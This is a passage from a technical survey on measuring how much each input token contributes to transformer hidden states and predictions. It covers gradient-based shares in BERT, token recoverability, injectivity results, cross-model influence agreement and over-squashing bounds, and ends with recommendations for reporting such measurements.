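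Jin and colleagues' own score is based only on the best route from a token to the answer. Each link has a resistance of one divided by its rollout weight, so a weight of 0.01 gives a resistance of 100. The score is one divided by the smallest total resistance of any route. It correlated with the average effect of the two replacements at 0.52 to 0.68. Across all 576 prompts of the final test, grouped by dataset, it beat rollout, attention flow and plain distance from the answer by 0.23 to 0.88. For finding the tokens behind an answer, one strong route seems to matter more than many weak ones. We can't tell from the comparison with rollout how well the score would work on a hidden state in a middle layer.

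Modarressi and colleagues made one comparison with hidden states as the target. For each layer of BERT, they multiplied the derivatives of its outputs by its input vectors, coordinate by coordinate, and took the Frobenius norm. They call this a modified HTA. On 256 SST-2 sentences, it agreed considerably better with GlobEnc's layer scores than with scores from the version that stops after the first normalisation. This supports measuring a whole layer, but because the comparison covers one layer at a time, it provides little evidence about shares traced through all 12. The modified HTA also took about two hours to compute on a consumer graphics card, while all the decomposition methods together took five seconds.

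### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on whether the question is about sensitivity, about what a position supplies, or about what would happen after a change. The costs below are for a 58-token sentence in BERT-Base:

| Question | Measure | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which positions did a head read from? | Attention weights, with the lengths of the vectors they multiply | One forward pass |
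| How much did each position supply within a layer? | Norm-based analysis to the end of the layer, or ALTI if opposing vectors should count for less | One forward pass |
| How would a layer's output change without what a position supplies? | Value Zeroing | 58 forward passes for all layers |
| How sensitive is a hidden state to small changes in each input token? | HTA | 768 backward passes for one hidden state, or 20 with random probes |
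| How far would a hidden state move if a word were different? | Replacing the word and measuring the distance | 58 forward passes for one replacement of every token |
| Which tokens does a prediction depend on? | Replacing the word and measuring the prediction, or gradient times input as a first estimate | 58 forward passes, or one backward pass |

Rollout needs only one forward pass and can give a rough picture of a whole network, preferably using measured residual strengths. In a text generator, one should compare its scores with a ranking by position alone before interpreting the scores of individual words. Claims about cancellation between layers require methods that keep vectors or derivatives intact until the end.

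The most important missing test of HTA is one that replaces words and measures the change in hidden states, since the ablation tests above measure predictions. One could replace each token in a few dozen sentences with one word and then with another, record how far each hidden state moves, and correlate the average distance with the shares, layer by layer. The agreement between the two replacements would provide a standard for judging the result, as in Jin and colleagues' study. If the two replacements correlate with each other at 0.65 and the shares correlate with the average distance at 0.6, the shares rank tokens about as well as the test can detect. If the shares correlate at only 0.2, they describe only the effects of small changes, and one shouldn't use them to judge which words matter to the hidden state.

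## Reading the shares: what has been measured in BERT and later models

Until someone replaces words and measures how far BERT's hidden states move, the published shares remain measurements of sensitivity to small changes. The most detailed ones still come from the 2019 experiment in which Brunner and colleagues introduced the method. It covers a single model, the pretrained BERT-Base that converts all text to lower case. Their main dataset was the development set of the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), which has 408 pairs of sentences that may or may not mean the same thing, with 21,723 tokens in total. (These two figures give 53 tokens per pair, although the paper reports an average of 58.)

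### BERT-Base, layer by layer

| After layer | Median share of a token in its own hidden state | Rough ratio to an even split of 58 tokens | Hidden states with a different token as largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 17.7 | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 8.4 | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 6.2 | 30% |

A token's share of its own hidden state falls from 100% to less than a third after a single layer. It keeps falling at every later layer, but more slowly, by 16 percentage points between layers 1 and 6 and by 4 between layers 6 and 12. In the first three layers, a token is always the largest contributor to its own hidden state. After layer 12, its share is only 10.7%, but it is usually still the largest contributor because the other 57 tokens average about 1.6% each.

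Most of the context comes from nearby tokens. The immediate neighbours contributed more than tokens at any other distance in the first, middle and last layers. The contribution of tokens 11 or more positions away was largest in the deeper layers, but each of these tokens still contributed less than a close neighbour. Attention can reach every position equally easily, so Brunner and colleagues conclude that BERT must have learned from its training text to rely more on nearby tokens. They don't report results for an untrained BERT, which would be a good control.

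The classification token does not follow the local pattern. On average, the two tokens directly before and after the separator between the sentences contributed most to its hidden state, although they were about 30 positions away from it. The second sentence also seemed to contribute more than the first.

Brunner and colleagues also traced a few words in one randomly chosen example, about whether a "foodservice pie business" fits a company's "long-term growth strategy". The verb "said" contributed most of the context for "he". Neighbouring words contributed to "fit" in the early layers, while its object, "strategy", and the matching word in the other sentence contributed later. The context for "long" came mainly from "term", and the hyphen between them contributed little. These patterns make grammatical sense, but one example can't show how common they are.

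From layer 4 onwards, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs contributed larger shares of their own hidden states than determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and pronouns did. The classification token's share started highest, with a median above 40% after layer 1, then dropped sharply at layer 4, as did the separator's.

Words with more meaning may mix less with other tokens, but the lengths of the embeddings could also explain part of the difference. Brunner and colleagues define the source as the embedding before BERT normalises it, which, as noted earlier, lowers the scores of tokens with long vectors. Repeating the comparison with the normalised embeddings as the source would separate the two explanations.

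The results were similar on two other datasets, CoLA (1,043 single sentences) and the first 4,000 examples of MNLI (155,964 tokens). The small differences on CoLA partly reflect its much shorter sentences. The result therefore doesn't depend on one collection of text, but all three datasets are in English and all the measurements use the same model, so they don't establish whether it holds for other languages or transformers.

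### Why a small share can go with near-perfect recovery

Brunner and colleagues recovered the right token from its last-layer hidden state 93% of the time, so a share of only 10.7% doesn't mean that a hidden state reveals little about which token it came from. They trained a linear map to predict the input embedding at the same position from each hidden state, then picked the input embedding from that example with the smallest angle to the prediction. They tested the map on examples it hadn't seen in training.

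This test is easier than it sounds. The map only has to pick out one of about 58 candidates, and guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time. The input embedding also includes the position vector, so the map could succeed even if a hidden state preserved only its position. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT discards much of the positional information after layer 3, which suggests that position isn't the whole explanation. Recovering a neighbouring token worked much less well, so the hidden states retain more about their own tokens than about neighbouring ones.

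For 30% of the last-layer hidden states, the largest contributor is a token other than the one at that position, but recovery fails for only 7%. So in at least 23% of cases, the map recovers the right token even though another token contributes more.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose token 1 is a number *u*, token 2 is a number *v*, and the hidden state is

$$h = (0.12\,u,\; v).$$

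The Jacobian blocks have norms 0.12 and 1, so token 1's share is 0.12/1.12 = 10.7%. But dividing the first coordinate by 0.12 recovers *u* exactly. Multiplying that coordinate by ten would raise token 1's share to 54.5% without adding any information about *u*.

A token can also have a large share and still be hard to recover from the hidden state. If the hidden state is the single number *u* + *v*, each token has a share of 50%, but neither can be recovered, since a hidden state of 3 could come from 1 and 2 or from 2 and 1. Recovery depends on whether the tokens' effects on the hidden state can be told apart, which the norms of the blocks don't measure.

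A recovery rate depends on the map used. A linear map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, but one trained on layer 12 recovered 94% at that layer and even more at most earlier layers. A nonlinear network trained to minimise ordinary distance instead of angle recovered 82% at layer 11. So although successful recovery shows that the information is present, a failure may only mean that the map was unsuitable.

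### Different prompts, different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that decoder-only transformers (text generators whose tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens) almost surely give different prompts different final hidden states at the last position. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights at the start of training.

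The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it exactly near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that gives the two prompts different final hidden states, so the function isn't zero everywhere, and random starting weights have zero probability of making it zero. They then show that a gradient descent step can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't make the two hidden states identical either.

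The theorem requires smooth activation functions, a finite vocabulary and context length, and finitely many training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It can fail if someone gives two vocabulary entries the same embedding or rounds the model's numbers to a few values. It doesn't cover BERT, whose tokens attend in both directions.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested real models by comparing the last-token hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, both far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

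They also recovered prompts exactly, but they used the hidden states at every position, not just the last. Their algorithm tries vocabulary entries at the first position until one reproduces the hidden state there, then moves to the next position. Recovering a prompt from only the hidden state at the last position is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that to future work.

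Two hidden states can differ and still be extremely close. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If positional information fades with distance, the two final hidden states get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, which assumes a fixed maximum length and guarantees only that the distance is above zero.

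Computers store numbers with limited precision. The common bf16 format represents numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/128, so rounding can erase much smaller differences. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, a Google model, for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero. The model began to answer "one" instead of "zero" when the row reached around 300 digits.

Sensitivity can affect how much information a hidden state keeps when the computer stores it with limited precision. If the hidden state (0.12*u*, *v*) is stored in steps of 0.01, values of *u* that differ by less than about 0.08 can become indistinguishable. This loss depends on the norm of 0.12 and not on the share of 10.7%, since doubling both coordinates would halve the 0.08 threshold but leave the share unchanged.

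### What "10.7%" means

The figure means that for half of the tokens, the norm of the token's own Jacobian block was at most 10.7% of the sum of the norms for all input tokens. It describes how sensitive the last-layer hidden state is to small changes in its own token, relative to the others. The hidden state could still be far more sensitive to its own token than to any other single token.

A share of 10.7% doesn't mean that 10.7% of the information in the hidden state comes from the word and 89.3% from context. Brunner and colleagues present the shares as a way to find out how much of a word its hidden state still contains, but the two-number example rules out that reading. Information also doesn't divide into shares that add up to 100%. In a decoder-only model that satisfies the injectivity theorem, the final hidden state determines every token of the prompt, so each token's identity is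 fully present. Brunner and colleagues say that mixing and recoverability aren't necessarily at odds, and leave the relationship between them open.

The figure also doesn't describe every possible change to the word, because the same attention computation shrinks some changes and amplifies others. Do and Thai found this in four transformer architectures.

### Influence on the logits of newer models

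Maiorca and colleagues measured influence on the logits of newer text generators, dividing by the total over all pairs of positions, as described earlier. With $J_{s,t}$ for the block that links the embedding at position *s* to the logits at position *t*, their score, the per-token marginal influence, is

$$j_s = \frac{\sum_{t \ge s} \lVert J_{s,t} \rVert_F}{\sum_{s',t} \lVert J_{s',t} \rVert_F}.$$

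This gives each token one score for its influence on all the predictions in a document. A high score could come from a strong effect on a few predictions or a weak effect on many. The formula therefore can't show which tokens contribute to a particular hidden state, and its values aren't comparable with BERT's 10.7%.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, these influence scores ranked tokens similarly to attention scores, with the average correlation of 0.635 reported earlier. When Maiorca and colleagues compared the attention scores for one document with the influence scores for another, the correlation fell to 0.022. They had already removed the average effect of position, so the agreement comes from the particular text rather than from a general pattern such as higher scores for early tokens.

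They then asked whether different models agree about which tokens are influential. For 16 models, they used the substitute mentioned earlier, the gradient of the actual next word's log-probability. They compared each model's ranking with the average of the other models, then repeated this after removing the model's own family from the average:

| Score | All other models | Other families only | Between two models |
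|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, without weighting by vector length | 0.861 | 0.808 | 0.765 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.772 | 0.677 | 0.630 |
| Gradient times input | 0.657 | 0.580 | 0.477 |

The correlations between different documents were only about 0.03. The middle column, which compares models from different families, is the better test of a general pattern because most of the 16 models belong to two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The correlation there is 0.677, so token importance is still largely similar across families, though less similar than attention.

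### The theorem about similar models

Maiorca and colleagues argue that models agree about influence because they make similar predictions. To prove a version of this, they consider two models whose logits differ by at most δ, even after a small shift in any one embedding. This alone doesn't guarantee similar derivatives. Adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(1000*x*) to a function, for example, changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. The theorem therefore needs three assumptions about both models:

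- Moving an embedding by a distance *r* changes each Jacobian block by at most *Mr*, where *M* is a fixed number. This is the smoothness assumption.
- Every prediction depends on the last token the model has read by at least some fixed amount.
- The average dependence on tokens more than *k* positions back falls to zero as *k* grows, however long the text is.

For small δ, the first assumption limits the difference between the two models' derivatives in any one direction to

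$$\eta = 2\sqrt{2M\delta}.$$

With *M* = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.28. For the ripple, *M* is 10,000 and the limit is 28, which is too large to be useful. The other two assumptions turn the limit on individual derivatives into a limit on the total difference between the models' influence scores. For a fixed *M*, this total shrinks to zero as δ approaches zero.

The measurements fit the theorem's general prediction. Among 26 pairs of models that share a tokenizer, pairs with more similar logits agreed more about influence (the correlation between the logit gap and agreement was −0.88). Maiorca and colleagues also checked the assumptions on samples and found no clear violations. But they acknowledge that sampling can't establish limits that must hold everywhere, and they don't use the samples to calculate the theorem's limit for any real pair. The total difference can never exceed 2, so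 a limit above 2 would be uninformative. The theorem also assumes that both models have the same input embeddings, whereas separately trained models learn their own.

In the checks, the block for the last token read had a median share of 22% to 48% of the norms for each prediction, depending on the model. This is much higher than the 10.7% for BERT, even though the documents could have up to 2,048 tokens. The comparison is loose because the target is different, and the current word naturally matters a lot for predicting the next one.

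The second result is that dependence on earlier tokens fell as a power of the distance, with an exponent between about one half and two thirds. A token 100 times as far away therefore had roughly a tenth to a twentieth of the influence. But there are so many distant tokens that, together, those more than 512 tokens back accounted for between a fifth and a third of the total dependence.

Maiorca and colleagues also measured influence in Mamba and RWKV-4 models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They estimated the norms with random probes and compared them with the average attention ranking of the transformers. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.47 for the four Mamba models and 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The two RWKV-4 models also did far better than a ranking based only on position. Which tokens matter therefore seems to depend largely on the text and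 the task of predicting it, and only partly on the attention mechanism, though the comparison used only one transformer as a reference.

### Images and the spread of influence

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) used the absolute value of the gradient with respect to the input to measure how much of the image affects the centre of each layer's output. In the transformers, influence shifted from local in the early layers to global in the later ones, while in ResNets, a type of convolutional network, it stayed highly local and spread gradually.

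This resembles the growth of distant contributions in BERT. But the study mapped where the gradients were large and didn't divide them into shares for each patch, so it has no figure to compare with the 10.7%. It also found that the residual connections mainly preserved the classification token in the lower layers and the image patches in the higher ones. BERT's classification token likewise contributed an unusually large share of its own hidden state in the early layers and much less later.

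### Over-squashing: bounds and measurements

Much of the recent work on sensitivity in text generators concerns over-squashing, a term from graph networks. Over-squashing occurs when information from many places must pass through a limited number of vectors, making the result insensitive to some of the inputs. Barbero and colleagues apply the idea to decoder-only transformers, where earlier tokens have more routes to the final hidden state.

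The effect appears in a toy network with three tokens and two layers, where each position averages itself and all earlier positions equally and there is no residual connection. After one layer, each token has a 33% share in the third position's hidden state. After two layers, the shares are 61%, 28% and 11%, because the first token has three routes to that position, the second has two and the third has one.

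*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* extends Barbero and colleagues' result to models with several attention heads. In the notation used for HTA, the bound has the form

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{routes from } i \text{ to } j} (\text{product of the weights along the route}),$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *C* is the most that any layer can stretch a change, and the weights combine attention with the residual connection. The bound limits how large a norm can be but doesn't estimate its actual size. If *C* is 1.5 and the model has 32 layers, the factor $C^L$ is about 430,000. Dividing the bounds by their total removes this factor, but what remains is a version of attention rollout, with all the problems of rollout described earlier.

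The derivation also holds the attention weights fixed. A derivative can be much larger when the weights respond to the input, as in the small attention head worked out earlier, so a bound that assumes fixed weights doesn't automatically apply to the true derivative.

Other papers make the same simplification. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) uses it to compare two ways of summarizing a text: the last hidden state and the average of all the final hidden states. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) extends the bounds to any two positions at any two layers. It argues that letting the attention weights depend on the tokens wouldn't change the pattern of routes. Even if so, this dependence could still change how much influence each route carries.

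Papers also define some terms differently. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) treats over-squashing and representational collapse as the same problem, which is worst at the last token, the one used to generate the next word. Barbero and colleagues define collapse as two different inputs producing nearly the same hidden state, and over-squashing as a hidden state having a small derivative with respect to some input token. Under these definitions, only over-squashing concerns the norms that HTA uses.

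*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* also describes an experiment on Gemma 7B that changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the hidden states moved across the model. They moved much more when the researchers removed the special token that marks the beginning of the text. Many heads send most of their attention to this token (almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B), and in a head the researchers examined, its value vector was very short. Attending to it therefore lets a head add almost nothing, which slows mixing. The experiment supports this account, but replacing a word is a large change, so it estimates the Jacobian norm only roughly. Removing a token that the model normally sees may also disturb it in other ways.

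The beginning token also complicates gradient shares. A hidden state can be very sensitive to this token's embedding, because a head that attends strongly to the token would pass on a change in the embedding even though the token's value vector is short. But the token is the same in every text, so it gives no information about the particular prompt. A large share for it would correctly measure sensitivity but would not show which words shaped the hidden state.

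The evidence from these studies is therefore of several kinds:

| Source | Models | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunner and colleagues | BERT-Base | Shares for hidden states at every layer | Jacobian norms |
| *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* | Vision transformers | Spread of influence across the image | Absolute gradients, without shares |
| Maiorca and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Mamba and RWKV-4 | Each token's influence on the logits | Jacobian norms estimated with random probes |
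| Maiorca and colleagues | 16 transformers | Agreement between models | Gradients of one log-probability per position |
| *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* | Gemma 7B | Movement of hidden states | Replacing a word |
| Barbero and colleagues, *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* | Decoder-only transformers in general | Limits on sensitivity | Upper bounds with fixed attention weights |

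Measurements support part of the over-squashing account. Herasimchyk and colleagues found extra influence near the beginning and end of texts. The number of routes can help explain the extra influence at the beginning, but not at the end. None of these studies gives a layer-by-layer table of shares, like the one for BERT, for the hidden states of a modern text generator.

### What to report

Anyone producing such a table should include enough detail for others to repeat and interpret it:

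- The exact model, whether it is pretrained or fine-tuned, and the numerical precision of the calculation.
- The source vectors, including whether they come before or after any normalisation of the embeddings.
- The target: which layers and positions, before or after normalisation, and whether it is a hidden state, a set of logits or a single score.
- The norm, whether the shares use squared norms, and any rescaling of the hidden coordinates. If the norms are estimates, the number of random probes and the sampling error.
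- The total that each norm is divided by, and the shares of special tokens, listed separately from those of words.
- The number of tokens each hidden state can depend on, the ratio of each share to an even split, and the sum of the norms before division.
- The median and the spread across hidden states, with results from an untrained model as a control where the claim is about learning.
- How far an embedding can move towards another word before the linear approximation fails, and whether replacing words gives a similar ranking.
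- Separate evidence, such as a recovery test, for any claim about information.
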